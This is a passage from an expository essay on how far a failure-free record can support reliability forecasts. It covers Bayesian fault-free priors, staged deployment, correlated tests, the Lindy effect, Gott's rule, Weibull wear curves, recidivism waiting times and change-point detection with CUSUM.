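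They also worked out how many trials an assessor would need for 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. With a uniform prior, she needs 4,602 if none fail and 9,229 if one does. If she states only how much of that prior lies below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, she needs 46,861 and 52,320 for the same two cases. She needs the extra trials because she has not committed to the details of the prior. These numbers are large partly because a uniform prior gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. An assessor with better prior evidence of reliability would need fewer trials.

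After a failure, engineers may want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing.

### Staged deployment

The table of worst cases shows that a short record supports a forecast about a period of similar length much better than one about a period 1,000 times as long. An operator could therefore begin with a short or small trial in service, and use each success to justify a longer or larger trial.

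Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that airliner certification works this way in practice. An aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, but only about 1,000 test flights before certification, so the worst-case forecast for its whole lifetime is barely above f. But a regulator initially needs a forecast for only perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record can support a forecast for a larger fleet over the next six months.

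*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving vehicles, which ties each stage to a conservative forecast for a limited period.

Suppose that f is 0.9, the aircraft has made 1,000 clean flights, and each new stage doubles the record, so that ten stages take it to about a million flights. The risk of a failure is at most 2.6% at each stage and at most 10% over all ten. The overall limit is lower than 26%, the sum of the ten worst-case risks, because no single q is the worst at every stage. A regulator who accepts a 2.6% risk each time may still be accepting a risk of nearly 10% over the whole programme.

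Staging reduces how much a faulty aircraft flies before people discover the fault, but it does not make the aircraft any less likely to fail eventually. Suppose the fault causes a crash once in 10,000 flights. If the fleet makes a million flights before anyone can react, there will be about 100 crashes. If each stage doubles the record, and the regulator grounds the fleet at the end of any stage with a crash, there will be about 1.5 crashes on average. If each stage is instead ten times as long as the record so far, the average is about five.

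That is a large reduction, but the people on the early flights still bear a risk that nobody has measured. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether those people agreed to take part. Rushby and colleagues have in mind an f above 0.99 for airliners, which would reduce the worst-case risk at each doubling to about 0.25%.

The saving depends on people noticing a failure and stopping in time. If the harm takes five years to appear and the fleet doubles every six months, about 1,000 times as many aircraft will be in service by then. If a single failure would be catastrophic and irreversible, finding it at an early stage does not help. Each stage must also resemble the next, because an airline that starts with short flights in mild weather learns little about icing.

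### When the trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that, for a system with a given failure probability, one trial's result has no effect on the next. But failures often come in clusters. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when the weather suddenly changes, and a program is more likely to fail again if one failure has corrupted its memory.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that ignoring dependence between trials can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their model uses the chance x that any given trial fails and the chance λ that a failure is followed by another. The trials are independent if λ equals x, while a larger λ means that successes and failures both tend to come in runs. In the extreme case where λ is 1, every trial has the same result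 as the first. A system with x = 1 in 100 then has a 99% chance of a clean record whether the test has ten trials or ten million, because trials after the first add no evidence.

No real system behaves exactly like this, but a bad test can have a similar effect. The test inputs may all happen to be easy, or the program that checks the answers may miss failures.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands. She wants to know whether it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000, and she thinks the trials may be correlated. As the system succeeds on more trials, her worst-case confidence first rises and then falls.

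A long run of successes can favour the explanation that a system is less reliable than the assessor requires. Suppose a system succeeds on a million demands in a row. If it fails independently on 1 in 100,000 demands, the chance of such a run is only about 1 in 22,000. If its chance of failure is slightly more than 1 in 10,000, but every trial has the same result as the first, the chance of the run is 99.99%. The longer the run, the more it favours the second explanation.

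Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no fault, because a fault-free system would also produce an endless run of successes. But she can't tell from the record whether the system is fault-free or its results are perfectly correlated, so her confidence levels off. Suppose she is 70% confident that the system has no fault and gives a 10% probability to positively correlated trials. In Salako and Zhao's model, her worst-case confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands cannot exceed 87.5%. If she were sure that the trials were independent, it would approach 100% as successes accumulated.

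In this model, a few failures can help, because a mixed record rules out the possibility that all trials must have the same result. With enough further successes, the assessor's confidence can then approach certainty, though this takes much more testing, and each extra failure increases the amount needed. It also works only if her initial suspicion of correlation was weak enough. If it was too strong, a few isolated failures leave her worst-case confidence at zero however long she continues testing.

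A failure in a safety system helps here only because it shows that the test can find failures, but it also disproves any claim that the system has no fault. An assessor can check the test more safely by planting known faults in a copy of the software and seeing whether the test catches them.

### What could justify a fault-free probability?

Haldane had a physical reason for his prior. One of his examples was a species of primrose with 12 pairs of chromosomes of about equal size. Two genes picked at random lie on different pairs 11 times in 12, and they then recombine in exactly half of the offspring. He could therefore put a probability of 11/12 on a recombination rate of exactly one half. No one can count anything comparable inside a new program to set a prior probability that it has no fault.

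Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using the history of similar products from the same organisation and the performance of its checks as evidence. If engineers know roughly how many faults such programs contain before checking, and what share the checks catch, they can estimate the chance that none remain. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) adds a third source, an operating record from another setting.

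Both sources depend on knowing that earlier products had no faults, and nobody can know that. At most, people have examined those products closely and used them for years without trouble. Even if this were enough, by Laplace's rule an assessor would need 98 fault-free products to reach an f of 99%. An assessor who turned to f because the system's own record was too short may not have records of that many earlier products.

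Strigini and Povyakalo avoid this problem by replacing "no fault" with a failure probability so low that it hardly matters over the prediction period. Long service can support such a claim about earlier products. The floor on the probability of survival then no longer lasts indefinitely. A system that fails once in a billion trials will almost certainly get through the next 10,000, but probably not the next ten billion.

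The design itself can also provide evidence. Bishop and colleagues think an expert can reasonably say that a system is so simple, and its proofs so thorough, that it may have no faults. They expect experts to be more comfortable saying this than saying that a complex system certainly has faults but almost never fails, since people are known to be poor at judging very small probabilities. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to consider 100 programs that met a particular group of requirements in the aviation software standard, and to estimate how many would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those requirements are meant to prevent. They also proposed counting the programs in service that have never failed, and acknowledged that both approaches have weaknesses.

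Sceptics reply, with good reason, that the result depends mostly on f, the assessor's prior probability that the system has no fault. An assessor who starts at 90% ends up 92.7% confident that the system will run without failure for a further period ten times as long as her record, while one who starts at 50% ends up 59.6% confident. If they disagree about f, the test will not settle it. The value of f may also be little more than compliance with a standard expressed as a number. Strigini and Povyakalo say that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions achieves a given failure rate, and they concede that the evidence needed to support f is not widely available. For now, they expect the method to be most useful to organisations that keep good records of their own products.

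The argument doesn't apply to some systems. Salako and Zhao allow that the protection system of a nuclear reactor may be simple enough to have no faults, but not that a self-driving car may be, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. They assume that the car's failure rate is above zero, so the probability that it never fails falls towards zero as the forecast gets longer. The argument also doesn't apply to machinery that wears out, however perfect its design. It is also hard to see what could justify a positive probability that a newly hired cashier will never make a mistake.

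## Why a longer past can predict a longer future

A shopkeeper can trust a cashier more after three good years than after three good days without thinking her perfect, partly because the worst cashiers rarely last three years. A long record can therefore justify predicting a longer future, even for a system that will eventually fail and doesn't improve with practice.

Suppose a warehouse holds power supplies from two factories, mixed together and unlabelled. Half are bad units that fail at a rate of 1 per year, and half are good units that fail at a rate of 0.01 per year. Neither rate changes with age. An engineer picks a unit at random and runs it for three years without a failure. A bad unit has a 5% chance of lasting that long and a good one has a 97% chance, so the probability that hers is bad has dropped from 50% to about 5%. The table tracks the whole stock over time.

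| Years in use | Bad units among those still working | Failure rate of those still working, per year | Chance that one of them lasts ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.505 | 45% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.278 | 66% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.058 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.017 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.010 | 90% |

Over ten years, the failure rate of the units still working falls by a factor of 50 because the bad units fail and the good ones remain. No individual unit improves. The owner who thought her control system was equally likely to be good or bad used the same arithmetic, except that her beliefs changed rather than the stock of units.

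### Selection and strengthening

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, calls this process winnowing and distinguishes it from real strengthening. An organism that adapts to stress, or an institution that learns from each crisis, may itself become less likely to fail.

Both processes can make a population's failure rate fall in the same way. If each member fails only once, we cannot tell from the failure times which process is at work. Ord suggests inspecting individual members or experimenting repeatedly on one of them. For example, the engineer could restore each failed unit to its original condition and restart it. If selection explains the falling rate, a bad unit will keep failing about once a year, however old it is. If use strengthens the units, the gaps between one unit's failures will lengthen.

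How far the trend can be extended depends on whether it comes from selection or strengthening. Selection cannot produce a unit better than the best in the original stock, which is why the failure rate in the table stops falling at 0.01 per year. Strengthening has no such limit, but it may depend on continued practice, and a pilot who stops flying may lose the improvement.

### What the average failure rate leaves out

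The average failure rate of the new stock is 0.505 per year. A unit with exactly that rate would have a 0.6% chance of lasting ten years, but a unit picked at random has a 45% chance. The bad half of the stock accounts for nearly all of the average rate, but each bad unit can fail only once, and these failures don't affect the other half.

Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, proved that treating the average failure rate as the true rate gives the lowest chance of survival consistent with that average, so this error can only underestimate survival. For example, two units that each fail at a rate of 0.1 per year each have a 37% chance of lasting ten years. If one rate changes to 0 and the other to 0.2, the average rate is still 0.1, but the average chance of survival rises to 57%, because the first unit's chance rises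 to 100% while the second's falls only to 14%.

An assessor who knows only the average can therefore use it as a cautious estimate for a single system, but it can mislead her badly when she chooses between two. Strigini and Wright compare a system known to fail on 1 in 10,000 demands with one that fails on 1 in 100 on average. The second looks 100 times worse. But if its average comes from a 99% chance that it never fails and a 1% chance that it always fails, it has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, compared with 90.5% for the first. It is the better choice if the system must survive more than about 100 demands. A single test would also show whether the second system always or never fails. Testing the first would not improve its forecast, because its failure rate is already known.

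This reversal happens only when the first failure permanently ends operation, as a crash does. If the owner can restart the system after each failure and cares about the total number of failures, the average failure probability gives the correct expected total. Over 1,000 demands, the expected total is 0.1 failures for the first system and 10 for the second.

### Clean years after an arrest

Employers who check criminal records face a mixed population of this kind. After a first arrest, some people soon offend again and others never do, so the group with no further arrests becomes less risky each year. *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009) cites a study that spent over 20 years following 962 people convicted of felonies in New Jersey. Among those who were arrested again, half were arrested within 2.2 years. Of those who stayed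 free of crime for ten years, only 3.3% had a new conviction in the next ten.

Selection is one cause, and change in the people themselves is another. Blumstein and Nakamura note that a stable marriage and steady work strongly predict giving up crime, and that most people offend less as they get older. Comparing people of the same age removes some of the effect of ageing, but it does not separate people who changed from people who were never likely to offend again. An employer may not need to know which applies, unless the job or marriage that kept someone out of trouble ends.

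In *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (2006), Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway asked how long people with a record remain more likely to be arrested than people without one. They used police data on 13,160 males born in Philadelphia in 1958 who lived there between the ages of 10 and 17. They compared the risk of arrest over time, and the chance of an arrest at age 25 or 26, for those with and without an earlier arrest. After five years the gap was small but still statistically significant, and it continued to narrow. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of Kurlychek, the lead researcher, the two risks become similar after six or seven years but do not match.

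Blumstein and Nakamura used a larger sample and a longer follow-up. They studied New York State's records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in 1980, covering the next 27 years, and concentrated on those aged 16, 18 or 20 at that arrest. For each later year, they calculated the chance that someone who had not been rearrested by then would be arrested for any offence except drink-driving. They then found when this risk fell to the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age.

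| First arrest for | Clean years needed if aged 16 | If aged 18 | If aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

At the crossing point, the risk was about 10% a year in every case. The general population's rate is an easier standard to meet than it may seem, because that population includes people with recent arrests. The rate is also the number of arrests divided by the number of people, so someone arrested three times counts three times.

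People who have never been arrested are a stricter comparison. Blumstein and Nakamura estimated their risk of arrest at under 3% a year, even at age 16. The risk for people with an old arrest came close to this but was still higher after 20 years. An employer therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept. For someone first arrested at 18, the upper confidence bound on the difference fell to five percentage points after 4.8 years for a property crime and 8.0 years for a violent one. Five points is a generous allowance, because an applicant whose risk was that much higher would be more than two and a half times as likely to be arrested as someone with no record.

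Blumstein and Nakamura also could not see arrests in other states. They cite a study in which 7.6% of released prisoners had an out-of-state arrest, so the true waiting times are probably longer. But their files left out people whose only arrests had been sealed by a court, which may have made the waiting times look too long. They counted arrests whether or not a conviction followed. They did not correct for time in custody, though they thought this mattered little for first arrests. Arrest records also miss offences police never connect to the offender.

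Later estimates for other states and other years of arrest were reasonably similar. Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway (2007), in *Enduring Risk*, repeated their comparison using police records for people born in Racine, Wisconsin, in 1942, and found little or no distinguishable difference after about seven years between those with an old record and those with none. In a study of people convicted in the Netherlands, young first offenders came to resemble people without convictions after about ten years. The waiting time depends on the place, the offence and the comparison group, but in all these studies it is years rather than decades. Employers had been choosing cut-offs without such evidence. Blumstein and Nakamura knew of no data behind the seven-year limit that the US government applied to port workers with certain convictions.

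### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect got its name in 1982, when the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot called it Lindy's Law after an anecdote about comedians' careers and Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. The writer Nassim Taleb developed the idea in *Antifragile* (2012). He would expect a book that has been in print for 40 years to stay in print for another 40. If it lasts ten more years, he would expect another 50.

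Ord found that people use the name for at least three different claims:

- In the broad form, expected remaining life increases with age, by any amount.
- In the mean form, average remaining life equals present age.
- In the median form, there are even odds that the thing will last as long again.

A known, constant failure rate produces none of these, because the time remaining then has nothing to do with the time already passed. Any steadily falling failure rate produces the broad form. The mean and median forms, if they hold at every age, both require a particular family of curves called Pareto distributions. For something that has reached age t0, the probability of surviving to a later age t is then:

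S(t) = (t0/t)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly the chance of survival falls. If t0 is the present age, the average remaining life is t0/(α − 1), which equals the present age when α is 2. The chance of reaching twice the present age is 1/2^α, which is one half when α is 1.

| | Mean form (α = 2) | Median form (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching twice the present age | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of reaching three times the present age | 1 in 9 | 1 in 3 |
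| Chance of reaching ten times the present age | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Median remaining life | 41% of present age | Equal to present age |
| Average remaining life | Equal to present age | Infinite |

The two forms contradict each other, so anyone who relies on the Lindy effect has to choose one. Taleb's book has a 1 in 4 chance of staying in print for another 40 years under the mean form and a 1 in 2 chance under the median form.

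The average is infinite, even though every lifetime is finite, because the median form gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting to 1,000 times the present age, a 1 in a million chance of lasting to a million times the present age, and so on. The average therefore depends entirely on lifetimes far longer than anyone has observed. Ord thinks it safer to use the median, and advises caution about any forecast many times longer than the record, since something outside the model may cut off the longest lives.

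### Why an unknown failure rate is enough

Taleb took the effect as a sign that old things have grown more robust. Ord showed that uncertainty about the failure rate can produce it even if things don't grow more robust.

Suppose a system has a constant failure rate k, and an assessor thinks every value from 0 to some maximum K equally likely. Averaging exp(−kt) over these values gives the chance of surviving to time t:

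S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ exp(−kt) dk = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When Kt is large, exp(−Kt) is close to zero and S(t) is nearly 1/(Kt). Doubling the time then halves the chance of survival, which is the median form of the Lindy effect and matches Littlewood and Strigini's even-odds result.

The assessor's estimate of the failure rate also falls, to about 1/t. If K is 1 per year, her estimate starts at 0.5 per year and falls to 0.1 after ten failure-free years and 0.01 after 100. Ord gives the example of a radioactive atom of an unknown kind. The atom is as likely to decay in its hundredth minute as in its first, but an observer who has watched it for 99 minutes has good reason to think it is one of the more stable kinds.

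The result holds even for some things that wear out. Engineers use Weibull curves to describe wear, with a failure rate of k × t^β for some positive β. Suppose β is known and k is again unknown, with every value from 0 to K equally likely. Averaging over k as before gives a chance of survival that eventually falls in proportion to 1/t^(β+1), which is a Pareto curve with α = β + 1.

If β is 1, for example, each unit's failure rate is proportional to its age, so it doubles between the ages of 10 and 20. But the units with high values of k fail early, and the average k among those still working drops to about a quarter of its value at age 10. The failure rate of the surviving group therefore roughly halves, although the rate of each unit in it has doubled. With α = 2, this is the mean form of the Lindy effect.

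The effect disappears if the failure rate grows exponentially with age, because selection cannot offset the increase. Ord suggests that this is why human lifespans do not show the effect. The risk of death rises exponentially in later life, and a 90-year-old can expect fewer further years than a 40-year-old.

The effect also depends on the possibility that k is very close to zero. If the assessor is certain that k is above some positive floor, the Lindy effect fades with time. Suppose k may have any value between 0.01 and 1 per year. At age 10, the median remaining life is about 8 years, not far below the 10 years it would be without the floor. At age 100 it is only 37 years, and at age 1,000 it is 63. It never exceeds 69 years, the median for a system whose rate is exactly 0.01. The power supplies had the same floor, and for them ten clean years were hardly more encouraging than five.

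The lower limit on the failure rate matters most for long forecasts. A one-year record is weak evidence about whether the rate could be below 1 in 100 per year, but a forecast for several centuries depends on whether it could.

Taleb later proposed another mechanism that involves no lasting improvement. Every member of a population starts equally healthy, its health then drifts up or down at random, and it dies when its health falls to some minimum. Those still alive after a long time have probably drifted upwards, but their health is as likely to fall from then on as to rise. Ord reports that this mechanism gives a very strong Lindy effect, with α = 1/2 and a median remaining life of three times the present age.

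### Gott's rule

Ord's derivation starts from a range of possible failure rates, but the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott claimed to need only the present age. Visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, he reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. If a quarter of its life had passed, it had 24 years left, and if three-quarters had passed, it had two years and eight months. He told a friend there was a 50% chance that its remaining life lay between those limits. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit, and in 1993 he published the method in the journal *Nature*.

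Under Gott's rule, the chance of something lasting at least Y times its present age into the future is 1/(1 + Y). The median remaining life therefore equals the present age, which is one form of the Lindy effect. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining life runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. Gott applied this to our species, which he took to be 200,000 years old, and concluded that it would probably last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

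He also tested the rule on 44 plays running in New York on the day his article appeared. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the predicted ranges. Of 313 world leaders in power on the same day, 94% left office within their predicted ranges, assuming that none of those still in power in 2016 will stay past the age of 100.

The tests are less impressive than they look, because the rule's upper limit is 1,521 times its lower one and most outcomes would fall within so wide a range. The rule can also be right on average across a group while being wrong about every member whose age we know. Suppose everyone in a town lives to exactly 80, and there are equal numbers of people at every age. The rule gives each resident a 50% chance of living as long again as they already have. Half of them will, because half are under 40. But a 20-year-old is certain to, and a 60-year-old is certain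 not to. Ord proves that, for any pattern of lifespans, estimates made this way at every moment of every life will be too low half the time and too high half the time, but he warns that this does not make them accurate.

### Caves's critique

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that Gott's reasoning fails once the observer learns the object's age. Gott starts from the claim that, for a wall of any given lifetime, a random visit is equally likely to fall at any point in that lifetime. From this he draws a conclusion about the lifetime of a wall of a given age. That step requires a prior over lifetimes, which Gott's original argument does not include.

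Caves found a second mistake in the idea of a random visit. A visit at a random moment will usually find no wall, because the wall has not gone up yet or has already come down. A visitor who does find one has evidence that it is long-lived, because a random visit is more likely to fall within a long life than a short one. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, describe the same effect in the search for signs of technology beyond Earth. Suppose that signals begin at a steady rate, that none lasts less than a year, and that their durations follow the mean form of the Lindy effect. Then 95% of all signals last less than about 4.5 years, while 95% of the signals we could detect last less than 20 years.

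Learning the age cancels this advantage exactly. Suppose builders put up walls at a steady rate, and half last 10 years and half last 100. Ten times as many 100-year walls as 10-year walls will be standing, so a visitor who comes across a wall should be 91% confident that it is a 100-year one. If she then learns that it is eight years old, her confidence should fall back to 50%, because a 10-year wall is that age for a tenth of its life and a 100-year wall for only a hundredth.

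The net effect of learning a thing's age is only to rule out lifetimes shorter than that age. Caves shows that this is true for any prior that does not depend on when the thing began. If nine walls in ten last 10 years and the rest last 100, an eight-year-old wall has a 90% chance of coming down within two years, whereas Gott's rule gives a 20% chance.

When the observer does not know a thing's age, the rule holds for any prior but cannot predict anything. To use it with a known age, the observer needs a prior in which the probability density of a lifetime T is proportional to 1/T². Caves interprets this prior as knowing of no time scale that matters to the thing, past or future. In reply to an earlier critic, Gott had defended a 1/T prior, which is meant to express complete ignorance of the lifetime's order of magnitude. He reached the same forecast from it, but only by repeating the mistake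 about random visits.

In many cases the time scale is known, and Gott's rule can then give the wrong odds. Caves describes a woman celebrating her 50th birthday, to whom the rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of living past 150. In another example, an excited atom has a known average lifetime of 20 minutes. If it has already lasted 15, Gott's rule gives it a 1 in 5 chance of lasting another hour, but the correct figure is 5%, the same as for an atom excited a moment ago. Gott conceded that his method does not apply to an atom whose decay rate is known.

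Caves also offered Gott a set of bets. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six over ten years old. For each one, he offered to bet $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its present age. If the rule were right, Gott would gain $500 per bet on average.

Institutions are a harder case because nobody has a life table for them. *Nature* had been publishing for 123 years when Gott's article appeared in it. Gott's rule gives the journal even odds of lasting another 123 years and a 1 in 10 chance of lasting more than 1,107. Caves thinks these odds reflect too much faith in human institutions, whose managers and loyal readers are replaced within a generation or a lifetime. He compared Gott's rule with a model in which an established journal closes at a constant rate of 1 in 60 per year, and another in which the rate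 falls with age but still reflects the 60-year scale.

| Further years of publication | Gott's rule | Constant rate | Falling rate with a 60-year scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 123 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| More than 492 | 20% | 0.03% | 3% |
| More than 1,107 | 10% | 1 in 100 million | 0.2% |

Caves did not claim that either alternative was correct. His choice of 60 years is a guess, and the large differences between the columns show how much a forecast over several centuries depends on such guesses. The three models' forecasts for the next decade differ much less. Gott's rule gives *Nature* a 92% chance of surviving the decade, the constant rate gives 85%, and the falling rate gives 89%.

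### When known lifetimes override age

Age is most informative when possible lifetimes vary widely and we have little other evidence about which to expect. If we find an unfamiliar machine that has been running for a year, we can reasonably expect it to outlast one switched on this morning. We already have records of millions of human lifespans, so one more person reaching 50 barely changes our view of how long people live.

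Whether a longer past predicts a longer future can also depend on how we classify the thing. An atom of an unknown radioactive isotope shows the Lindy effect, but once a chemist identifies the isotope, the atom's age no longer helps predict how long it will last. Some animals show the effect for only part of their lives. Ord mentions insects, frogs and rodents, many of which die very young. One that survives this period has, on average, more life ahead of it than a newborn, until old age raises its risk of death again.

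Direct evidence of a thing's present condition often matters more than its age or the typical lifetime of its kind. Caves points out that anyone who wanted to know whether a play would close soon would look at its accounts and recent attendance. If the theatre has been half empty for months, knowing when the play opened adds little.

The owner of the control system might have such evidence too. Suppose its maker has run identical units for a total of a million hours and recorded 100 failures, and that every unit has the same constant failure rate. Before testing her own unit, the owner can put its chance of 10,000 clean hours at about 37%. After 1,000 clean hours, its chance of another 10,000 is still about 37%, because her test adds only a thousandth to the hours the maker has already recorded.

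But the maker's 100 failures might all have come from a bad tenth of the units, each failing about once in 1,000 hours, while the rest never fail. The average failure rate would be the same, but in that case the owner would start with a 90% chance of 10,000 clean hours, and her own test would raise it to 96%. To know how much her record adds, she needs to ask the maker both how many failures there were and which units failed.

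## Failure rates that drift or jump

Even if the maker of the control system answers all the owner's questions, the answers only cover how its units have behaved so far. Her own unit may be wearing out, or a change in its surroundings may suddenly make it much less reliable. In either case, its trials are not exchangeable, and she needs some idea of how the failure rate changes before she can forecast reliability.

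### Gradual change

The usual model of gradual change is the Weibull curve, which the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull introduced in 1951, according to IEEE's *Weibull distribution*. It gives the chance of surviving to time t as:

S(t) = exp(−(t/L)^k)

L sets the time scale, and 37% of units survive to age L. The failure rate falls with age if the shape, k, is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. (In Ord's formulas, k was the failure rate itself.) Doubling a unit's age multiplies its failure rate by 2^(k − 1), so the rate drops by 24% if k is 0.6 and rises by 41% if k is 1.5.

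Many products go through all three patterns. A plot of their failure rate against age is often shaped like a bathtub, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency. The rate starts high but falls quickly over the first few weeks or months because the weak units drop out, as happened with the power supplies. IEEE's *Failure Rate* attributes these early failures to manufacturing and assembly defects. The rate then stays steady for a long period, in which most failures are due to outside stresses. Finally, fatigue and corrosion push the rate up again.

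The table shows three units that each have a 99% chance of surviving their first hour.

| Hours of use | Chance of survival if k = 0.6 (falling rate) | If k = 1 (constant rate) | If k = 1.5 (rising rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 96% | 90% | 73% |
| 100 | 85% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 0.004% | Practically zero |

One clean hour is equally probable in all three cases, so it doesn't favour any of them. Yet the chance of reaching 100 hours ranges from 85% to almost zero.

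Testing more units for the same hour improves the estimate of k only slowly. Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 units for an hour, ten fail, and her best estimate of k from the exact failure times is 1. The 95% confidence interval still runs from about 0.5 to 1.7, which includes all three values in the table. NIST notes that the precision of such estimates depends on the number of failures, not the number of units or the length of the test. A test in which five of ten units fail is therefore more informative than one in which two of 1,000 fail.

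A longer clean record has the same weakness. Suppose the owner's unit had a 5% chance of failing in its first 1,000 hours and didn't fail. Its chance of running for another 10,000 hours is 85% if k is 0.6, 60% if k is 1 and 16% if k is 1.5.

NIST gives the example of car fuel pumps with a k of 1.5 and an L of 8,000 hours. In cars that run for 800 hours a year, 3% of the pumps fail in the first year. A buyer who assumed a constant failure rate would expect about 15% to fail within five years, but about 30% do.

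Engineers can sometimes get more failures to study by running units hot. If heat only speeds up the ordinary process of failure, k stays the same, so they can estimate it from a hot test. They also need to know how much faster the process runs, which depends on its activation energy, a measure of its sensitivity to heat. By NIST's figures, 100 hours at 125°C are equivalent to about 13,300 hours at 25°C if the activation energy is 0.5 electronvolts, and to about 1.8 million hours if it is 1. Each kind of failure has its own activation energy, so the engineers must know which kind they are studying. They must also assume that no new kind of failure appears later, because a test that covers only the flat part of the bathtub curve doesn't show when wear will begin.

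### A ceiling on long forecasts

Some changes are sudden. Suppose a restaurant's food is good until its present chef leaves and bad afterwards, and each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she leaves. The chance that the food stays good is 97% for another 30 days, 69% for another year, and 2.6% for another ten years.

A customer who has eaten there happily for ten years can't improve on these figures. His record shows that the chef has not left yet, but it doesn't help predict whether she will leave tomorrow. A newcomer who sees her at work in the kitchen should make the same forecast.

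If a good state has a probability of at least c of ending each day, no record can raise the chance of m more good days above (1 − c)^m. For a 90% chance of a good year, c must be no more than about 1 in 3,500. *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) points out that when the daily chance of a change is constant, the time between changes does not depend on the observed data.

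This ceiling applies even to a system with no faults. Earlier, a system that was 90% likely to be fault-free had at least a 90% chance of surviving any period. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that a change in its surroundings makes it fail, its chance of surviving ten years is at most 2.6%.

A customer who does not know c has to estimate it from past changes of chef. If three chefs have left in the past ten years, a 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 420 per day, so the chance of keeping the present chef for a year could be anywhere from 42% to 94%. Even ten years of daily meals gives little evidence about c, because it includes only three departures. If he has instead seen no departures in 1,000 days, the rule of three gives an upper bound on c of 3 in 1,000 per day. At that rate, the chance of keeping the chef for another year is only 33%.

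These estimates assume that chefs have always left at the same rate and always will. The rate may rise if the owner cuts their pay or a rival restaurant opens across the road. The customer could estimate how often the departure rate changes, but he would have even fewer examples to learn from, and he would have to assume that the changes come at a steady rate. Any attempt to model changes in that rate would need a similar assumption of stationarity.

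Statistical methods for detecting changes make the same assumption. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) notes that the standard Bayesian method treats the data between two changes as coming from a single unchanging process. *BLAST* (2025), which applies the method to images, recommends using knowledge of how changes arise to set the rate at which they occur, and suggests a constant rate if that knowledge is missing. For the restaurant, learning that the chef has signed a two-year contract may be more useful than counting departures.

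### Discounting old evidence

An assessor who expects change but cannot say when it will happen may simply give old evidence less weight. Suppose each clean day keeps 99% of its weight from one day to the next. Today counts as one day, yesterday as 0.99 of a day and the day before as 0.98. After 69 days, a clean day counts for half. The weights of an endless record add up to:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

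If evidence keeps 99% of its weight each day, a clean record of any length counts as at most 100 days of fresh evidence. A record of 100 days counts as 63, and a record of a year counts as 97. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate never falls below about 3% per day. If evidence keeps 99.9% of its weight each day, the limit is 1,000 days and the bound can fall to 0.3%.

Discounting past evidence greatly changes long forecasts. If all failure rates are considered equally likely beforehand, ten clean years give a 91% chance of another clean year. If those ten years count as only 100 days of evidence, the chance is 22%.

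Discounting is a crude way to allow for change, because it discards old evidence, including failures, at the same pace whether or not anything has changed. A program that mishandles 29 February may fail on one leap day, but by the next, that failure will have less than a millionth of its original weight. The assessor also has to choose the discount rate based on how quickly she thinks things change. If she has no evidence for that view, the 3% bound mostly reflects her choice of rate.

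### Detecting a change

An assessor can instead keep all the evidence at full weight until there are signs of a change. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple way to detect a change, now called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"). It keeps a running score that rises with each failure and falls with each success, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose a machine normally fails on 1 trial in 100, and its owner wants to know if that rises to 1 in 10. A failure would be ten times as probable after the change, while a success would be only slightly less probable, so it takes about 24 successes to cancel the evidence from one failure. She therefore adds 24 points for each failure and subtracts one for each success, without letting the score go below zero. If she sets an alarm to sound when the score reaches 25, it will sound when a second failure comes within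 24 trials of the first.

The table gives the average number of trials before an alarm, starting from a score of zero.

| Alarm threshold | No change (1 in 100) | Failure probability doubles (1 in 50) | Failure probability rises tenfold (1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 points (any failure) | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 25 points | 567 | 180 | 21 |
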